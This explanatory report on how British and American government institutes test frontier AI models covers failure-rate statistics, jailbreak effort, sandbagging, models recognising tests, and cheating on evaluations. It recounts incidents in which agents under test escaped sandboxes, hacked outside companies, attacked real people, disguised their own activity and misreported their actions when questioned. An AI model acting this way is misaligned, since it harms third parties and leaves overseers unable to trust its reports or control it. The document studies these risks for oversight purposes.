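Testers also have to allow for luck. If a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of dangerous requests and testers run *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before this chance drops below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so if testers see no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

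If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is at most 0.1%. The real rate may be much lower, but at 0.1%, a million requests would produce 1,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. They could perhaps automate that many short questions, but not that many attempts at a task that takes hours.

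The same calculation applies to a model's abilities. For most results in its Trends Report, AISI gave each model ten attempts at each task. With so few attempts, 3/*n* is slightly too high, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the success rate of a model that fails all ten. At that rate, the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten further attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. Failure on many similar tasks is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is one reason AISI uses large sets of them.

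All this assumes the trials resemble the requests people will make later. A determined attacker breaks that assumption by looking for the rare wording that works, then using it repeatedly or publishing it. Suppose only one wording in ten million gets past a safeguard. A test of 3,000 random wordings would almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who knew the right one could succeed nearly every time. The failures would also stop being independent, because everyone who copied the wording would get the same result.

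Attackers with no insight can also keep trying. If a safeguard failed at random on 0.1% of requests, someone who sent 3,000 requests would have a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. Developers can make this harder by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts, as OpenAI does.

### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

Because attackers search for weaknesses, AISI measures how long its experts take to find one. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered dangerous questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

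The effort needed to get past safeguards had risen, though. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's.

The comparison covers only one pair of models and one kind of misuse, so it cannot show how quickly safeguards in general are improving. AISI did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came from the same developer. The expert attacked the first model through a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new and complex technique. If the first model's developer had fixed the known weakness, that model might also have taken hours to break, so part of the fortyfold rise may be due to this one unfixed weakness.

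The first attack succeeded on 98% of the forbidden requests and the second on 89%. AISI counted a success whenever the model complied, without checking whether the information was correct or whether a beginner could use it. It expected a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. The seven hours are therefore good evidence that at least one developer had made an expert attacker's work harder, but a poor guide to how soon an amateur could build a weapon.

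Other results in the report show that protection was uneven. For one model, AISI's experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but 10 minutes for another kind of request. They broke an open-weight model in 20 minutes. Of two recent models from different companies, one took about ten times as long to break as the other for the same kind of misuse.

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attack. In data from a public hacking competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into it. Testers therefore cannot assume that a company's next model will be as well protected as its last.

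The hours needed to break a model's safeguards can also fall after a test. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has automated the search for jailbreaks, a developer can't infer much about how long its safeguards will last from the hours an expert needed to break them. Even so, a delay has some value if governments and companies use it to prepare for the ability the safeguards block.

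### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with real users.

AISI has confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations old, can subtly sandbag (underperform on purpose) when told to. It has not caught one doing so unprompted. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none in which a model wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

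If every record were an independent trial and the monitor missed nothing, the upper bound on unprompted sandbagging would be about 0.1% of runs. AISI accepts that its monitors might have missed some cases. It had also tried classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. One difficulty is that deliberate mistakes can look the same as honest ones.

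Models can also work out a lot about where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had put in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed it reasoning about the test environment.

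When a model recognizes that it is being tested, conduct tests suffer more than capability tests. A model that recognizes a hacking exercise may still perform at its full ability, so testers learn what it can do. A conduct test is meant to show how the model would act if the consequences were real, and testers learn much less if the model detects that they are not. AISI's sabotage tests of Claude Mythos Preview had this weakness.

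GPT-6 Astra may also have treated AISI's simulations as a game when it carried out unauthorised attacks in them. Developers still cannot safely dismiss such results, because agents have attacked real targets too.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems, and thought OpenAI would probably notice worse ones. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to hide them. A clean result on a conduct test is therefore hard to interpret, because a well-behaved model and a skilful deceiver could produce the same result. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell the two apart through ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

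### Models that cheat on a test

Cheating can make a model's successes on a test less trustworthy, though they are otherwise more trustworthy than its failures. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive.

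AISI checked five models on its hacking tasks, which CyberScoop lists as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat in some of their attempts, unprompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

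In one case AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Questioning the models did not reliably reveal their forbidden actions. They did not always disclose what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the forbidden action. Sometimes a model's reasoning covered whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

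AISI's researchers read the records of its published capability tests by hand to check for cheating. To the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any result they have reported. This check protects AISI's figures as long as people can still recognise cheating in the records. It also takes time, which is scarce shortly before a release.

The American institute, then called CAISI, had found the same problem in late 2025, when it searched its old test records for cheating. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had got the answer from the internet three times and OpenAI's o3 once. On a set of 498 software repairs, o4-mini passed five with changes that would not have fixed the real problem. CAISI thought successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, but attempts were much more common.

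A few false successes can still distort a small test. CAISI's worst results came from a set of 15 tasks involving known software flaws, where at least five models passed the automatic scoring without exploiting the intended flaw. If a model tries each of the 15 tasks once, one false success raises its score by almost seven percentage points. CAISI had collected the records for other purposes, and the models and numbers of attempts varied, so its counts are not a sound basis for ranking the models by honesty.

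By the summer of 2026, cheating by a model could make a test almost useless. METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The measured length depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
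|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting cheats as successes would credit it with work it had not done. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own figures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that OpenAI did disclose the behaviour in its system card.

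### Whether release is the right moment

A test before release makes the most sense if the danger begins when outsiders can use the model. This is largely true of misuse, because a criminal cannot ask a model for help without access to it. But in 2026 several models reached outside systems while their developers were still testing them.

The most serious known case at OpenAI happened in July, while the company was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. OpenAI had isolated the models from the internet and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their true abilities. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied approved software. They used it to break into other OpenAI systems and get onto the internet.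 They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material related to the test. The information they took helped them score higher.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said the models were its own. The agents had been operating over a weekend. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its coding platform but does not, by default, monitor models undergoing evaluation.

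In May, agents had already begun using the same internal service to communicate with each other, and in early July they had compromised it, causing an outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in explaining what went wrong. These tasks resemble AISI's impossible task. Testers need very hard tasks to find the limit of a model's abilities, but such tasks may also encourage it to break the rules.

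*When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that in early April Sam Bowman, Anthropic's head of model safety, received an email from a Mythos model under test, telling him that it was on the internet. By September Anthropic had also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In March, developers affiliated with China's Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency. AISI's own agents acted against real people during a hacking test that summer, and the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as "one of several" such incidents in the sector.

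A government test just before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents. The model responsible for much of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so such a test might never have applied to it. The US centre had already tested the other model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had released it.

Many people inside a company may also use a model before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During internal use, a model could misbehave on the company's own systems, where it may have access to valuable code and research.

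AISI has come to a similar view. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October 2026, says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to work with developers on better technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not asking for compulsory requirements.

Developers had accepted part of this idea before the incidents. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). That wording lets each company decide when an early assessment is necessary. The companies also promised to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that they could not publish.

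Testing earlier has drawbacks. The institute would have to test the finished model again before release, and each extra test takes staff and computing power and may give a model with few safeguards another chance to escape. Earlier tests also lack a trigger as clear as a release date, because internal use can grow gradually from a few researchers to the whole company.

For biological misuse, testing shortly before release still makes sense if the developer is willing to delay the release. For escape and sabotage, testing needs to happen before the developer gives a model powerful tools, and the developer needs to monitor the model continuously after that. OpenAI says in its technical report that its product protections would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, running the test without those protections was more dangerous in this respect than selling the protected model.

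The public may not hear about incidents at this stage. According to Booth, California and New York require developers to report only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

### What changes after release

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools, and both can change after release. AISI found that in late 2024 the best tools built by outsiders raised the success rate on a standard set of software tasks by almost 40% compared with a simple setup. The advantage later shrank, but AISI could not tell whether this would last. Developers also update their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the new version may pass a test that the old one failed.

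Changes after release can also make a model safer. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer of a closed model can fix the safeguard for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because users run their own copies and can easily remove the safeguards.

Some developers of open models leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this method on models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective, but that the effect would not necessarily last after fine-tuning. A user who trains the model further may be able to put back what the developer left out. A test of the original download would not reveal this unless the testers also trained the model further.

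Tests of closed models also now give less advance warning about open ones. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model today, defenders may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

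### The claims a clean report can support

A test report is clean if the testers found nothing alarming. What a reader can conclude from it depends on the kind of test.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a hacking task every time | It did not succeed with those tools, that budget and that number of attempts | Whether a richer or more patient attacker could make it succeed |
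| Experts fail to break the safeguards in the time available | The safeguards resisted those experts for that long | Whether someone else will find a jailbreak and publish it |
| The model behaves well in simulated work | It behaved well in those scenarios | Whether it recognised the test, and what it would do with real power |
| No test finds a serious danger | The testers did not find the dangers they looked for in that version | Whether it has other dangers, or will acquire some after an update |

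A capability score means more if the report gives the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. A conduct test means more if the testers could read the model's reasoning and check it for signs that the model had identified a possible test. Readers also need to know whether the testers had the final version and which safeguards were on.

A clean report can support a decision to release a model, alongside evidence about the developer's monitoring and security, but it cannot establish that the model is safe. An alarming result is usually easier to act on, because if testers confirm that a model can carry out an attack, the developer knows that its safeguards have to prevent that attack.

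Clean reports would mean more if developers gave testers access before using a model internally, let them read its full reasoning, and submitted major updates for another test. A law could require these steps, or developers could agree to them voluntarily, but neither would give testers a reliable way to detect sandbagging.

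## Whether the institutes have the means and the independence

Testers learn more about a model when they give it more computing power, repeat each task and read the records. This takes money and skilled staff, and the two institutes have very different amounts of both.

### Money, staff and computing power

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press investigation that ABC News carried in November 2026. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. The US centre has the smaller budget even though most of the leading Western developers are American.

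Developers spend far more than the institutes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its strictest duties only to companies with more than $10 billion in AI spending. A company that spread $10 billion over three years would still spend more than 300 times as much each year as the US centre and about 40 times as much as AISI. The $25 million that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025 would have funded the centre for two and a half years.

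These comparisons exaggerate the problem, because a tester doesn't have to train models or serve millions of customers. The price of a good test is a better guide. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The US centre's entire budget would cover 100 to 200 flaws. Intelligence agencies may already know of some such flaws, which could give government testers an advantage over private ones.

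The centre can also call on other agencies, which supply evaluators and probably lead the classified tests, so the American government can do more than the centre's budget suggests. AISI has built up more expertise of its own. UK AISI (2024) reported that its parent department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

Limited computing power constrains even AISI, which has acknowledged giving models less of it than they could have used. In 2026 the institute released a tool that ends a test once the estimates are precise enough, so that testers can use their computing power where the results are still uncertain.

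More money for the US centre would therefore probably lead to better tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees some value in strengthening it.

### AISI's incident of summer 2026

AISI lost control of one of its own tests despite its larger budget. In July 2026, agents in a hacking challenge attacked real people. The challenge used seven models to compare a new simulated company network with an existing one, and AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

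On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, staff soon found that an agent had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days.

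When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are only a rough guide to how the models differ, because some agents built on what earlier ones had done, so the runs were not independent.

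AISI found several faults in its own work. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. This does not fully explain the attacks, since some agents attacked even when they had everything they needed. AISI also had no system for watching the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

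A bigger budget could have paid for live monitoring, but leaving internet access open was an error of judgement. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

AISI designed the test, discovered the attack and published the details itself, so this incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a developer's products. Some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were such stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

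AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. On 1 October it announced that, with help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests and their environments. It resumed most testing that week and described the work as a first phase. During the roughly two-month pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A problem at one institute can therefore leave a gap in testing just when several models come out.

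The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and questioned it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

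The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but other developers' models produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. If testers dismissed such behaviour as play-acting, they could miss a model that would do the same to real people.

Anthropic reached a partly similar diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company blamed this incident and three others on weak operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so AISI could have known about them before it gave the agents internet access.

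### The US centre in 2026

The US centre had a worse year for leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Fall resigned less than two weeks before the deadline for the government's framework for reviewing new models. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

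In July the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. By August, however, the centre had stopped publishing safety reports, and Congress was asking why. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the centre for its November article, officials did not answer them and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and the study of AI risks he had commissioned.

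UK AISI kept publishing. Its website lists about 40 posts from February to late October 2026, including eight after the incident report. Many of them describe methods or partnerships, so the public learned less about particular models than the total suggests. But the institute also published detailed results for leading commercial models, including the unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra.

The American halt makes the centre's work hard to judge. The centre could be testing models thoroughly and warning developers privately, or the changes of director could have stalled much of its work. It also tests models with reduced safeguards, so it faces some of the same dangers as AISI. If an AI agent attacked somebody outside one of its tests, the public might not find out unless the government or the victim chose to disclose it.

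In the autumn, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. They did not publicly name the office or say what staff had to report, which limits what can be concluded from their account.

Critics fear that political appointees could use this line to change or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. The administration's conduct gives the critics some support, since it has promised not to hold back AI companies and fired a director within days. The centre had stopped publishing before the reported request, so the new line cannot have caused the halt,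 though it could help prolong it.

Others think that closer ties to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Influence matters because the centre cannot block or delay a release itself. In June 2026, senior officials persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. A warning that reaches such officials quickly could protect more people than a published report that nobody acts on.

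Both readings could be right, since the White House might give the centre a larger budget and also control what it publishes. But informal influence is easy to lose when officials change jobs or priorities, and the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. If the centre resumed publishing, including results the industry disliked, that would be good evidence against the critics. A larger budget would support the hopeful reading but would not show whether the findings were independent.

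AISI is not independent of politicians either. It is part of a government department, and ministers decide its budget and remit. When AISI wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, it was following the government's policy, so the statement is weak evidence of what its researchers think.

### How testers come to depend on developers

Neither institute relies on fees from the companies it tests, which removes a conflict of interest that many private evaluators have. But both depend on developers for access, and a tester that expects to need access to a company's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one.

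AISI's recent record shows little sign that it gives in to this pressure. In August it reported that nearly all the unauthorised actions came from Mythos 5. In September the press reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. This may reflect a wider cutback in testing rather than a punishment, since Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after the incidents and AISI had suspended its own most dangerous ones. AISI still published the critical reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 after losing access to Mythos 5.1.

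Another government can also interfere with access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Politico's reporting that the White House asked the two companies to withhold from AISI the models they released on 22 September until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of both the US government and the companies, and a British law could not fully remove that dependence.

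Confidentiality limits what the public learns. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had tested 22 models without naming them but had published only two detailed evaluations, of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI now names models more often, though its Trends Report still compared the safeguards of unnamed ones. Anonymity may make companies readier to accept unflattering research. But it also prevents customers from identifying and avoiding the weakest models, which reduces the market pressure that defenders of voluntary testing rely on.

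Hiring and joint research bring AISI closer to the companies it examines. It recruited some of its early leaders from Google DeepMind. They know how developers build models and where to look for problems, but some may hope to return to an industry that pays better than government. AISI has also studied the poisoning of training data with Anthropic and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A researcher who works with a company on one project may find it harder to criticise the same colleagues in the next. These ties create a risk of bias but do not prove it, and AISI could hardly study unreleased models without working closely with their developers.

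Developers can influence what an institute publishes without having a formal veto. A company that supplies the model, explains its safeguards and discusses the findings every week has many opportunities to argue for gentler wording. On 23 October AISI published its inquiry into Mythos 5 alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two organisations coordinated the timing but describe their analyses as independent. AISI's conclusions were still critical, including the finding by Järviniemi and colleagues that Mythos 5 often attacked where it had acknowledged that people would get hurt.

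Anthropic has also developed practices for outside evaluators to follow when they test its models. After the incidents, a developer has good reason to insist on secure testing. But a company could also use such rules to narrow the tests, by forbidding internet access or refusing to turn off a safeguard. The institutes would be in a stronger position if they agreed on security standards with several developers and published them, so that no company could set the rules for its own tests.

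### When one agency sets the threshold and applies it

Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency, not the US centre, decides which models need special review. The director both sets the hacking threshold and judges models against it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise and authority to catch mistakes.

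The agency could set the threshold too high, which would let dangerous models avoid review, or too low, which would delay harmless ones. It could also set a sensible threshold but test a model badly, for example by giving it too few tokens to finish a long attack. Outside researchers cannot look for these errors because the benchmark is classified. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they may lack the time or technical knowledge to repeat the tests.

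AISI also chooses and scores its own tests, so combining the two roles isn't unusual. But AISI publishes much of its method, and other researchers can compare its results with their own. The NSA's decisions also have larger consequences, because they determine which models the government asks to review before release.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-government organisations that do research for federal agencies under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve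 cloud computing services for government use.

She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Companies could then see how to qualify, and outsiders could check whether officials had chosen partners for good reasons.

Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Her proposal would probably help catch technical errors, since a second team could repeat the tests or question the threshold without publishing the classified questions. It would be less effective against political pressure, because the research centres, though independent of AI developers, depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors report their disagreements to Congress as well as to the agency that pays them.

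## Whether developers submit their models and act on the results

Even well-funded, independent testers can only examine the models they receive. Since late 2024, the leading Western developers have given AISI early access to many of their major models. But the record has a gap in September 2026, and outsiders know little about American testing or about models from Meta and xAI.

### The record since 2024

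Developers were slow to submit their models. In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give the British institute a new model before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the British institute only after releasing it.

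The table lists major releases for which system cards, institute reports, official statements or the press give some evidence.

| Release | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI o1 (late 2024) | Both institutes tested them before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | AISI received it after release |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Both institutes attacked several versions of the safeguards |
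| ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 (summer 2025) | AISI tested the safeguards of both, and the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent |
| Gemini 3 (late 2025) | AISI had access before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI tested it before release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI and the US government tested the safeguards before release |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | The US centre tested it before general release |
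| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | AISI tested its hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September 2026) | AISI tested it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September 2026) | The White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold them from AISI until US agencies had tested them |
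| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) | AISI tested the model, almost certainly before release |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | AISI tested the open models |
| Models from xAI and Meta | The British government declined to say in January 2026 |

Some of these entries rest on a single line in a document. For example, Anthropic mentions AISI's tests of Opus 5 in the model's system card. The evidence for Gemini 3 is a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to the model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities.

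Six months later, while defending the voluntary system in Parliament, Narayan named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that submitted their recent core models. He did not name xAI or Meta. They may have refused, or AISI may not have asked, or the government may have promised to keep the tests confidential.

The US centre has had an agreement with xAI since May 2026, and Microsoft has agreements with both institutes, but these agreements do not show which models the institutes have tested, if any. The US government had announced agreements with five companies by May 2026, and Meta was not among them. Meta may also escape the White House's review of new models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models, while Meta is developing open ones.

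If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the institutes can test the model without the developer submitting it. They can then tell governments what the model can do, but they can't warn the developer in time to change the release.

### How AISI missed Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, went to selected American organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although it had given access to similar American bodies.

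ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. That can only be true of the period after the slow start in early 2024. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

AISI could still examine the model later, but it had lost the period when Anthropic could most easily change the safeguards, as Ticong points out. It could also use Fable 5.1 like any customer, but the safeguards would block many of the hacking and biology tasks that AISI uses to measure a model's abilities.

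Other outsiders did test the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), METR examined whether it could speed up AI research, and private firms attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on this and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it produced one by combining Fable's harmless-looking answers with the work of a weaker model. Another firm, Gray Swan, built an automated attacker that asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

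These results are reassuring about Fable's safeguards, but they do not replace AISI's tests. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so if its experts had failed to find one in Fable, that would have been stronger evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic had also contracted some of the private testers.

In response to the news, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. AISI had therefore lost access to one important model, but not to American models in general.

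The dispute grew on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had drafted the secret review framework. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

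A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had withheld the models released on 22 September.

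### What has happened to British access since

The American government changed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access to their models without objection from the administration. Reuters, in a story carried by the Straits Times, said the president's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately replied to requests for comment. The new policy allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to.

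Anthropic seems to have used this permission. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days later, includes the new system card's contents list, which has a section on AISI's testing. AISI had therefore almost certainly tested the model before its release.

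The section is in the part of the card on alignment, so it is good evidence that AISI ran some kind of test of the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that AISI got back everything it had before, such as enough time to test hacking ability and versions of the model without safeguards. It does not establish whether OpenAI has resumed early access.

### Commercial pressure or government pressure

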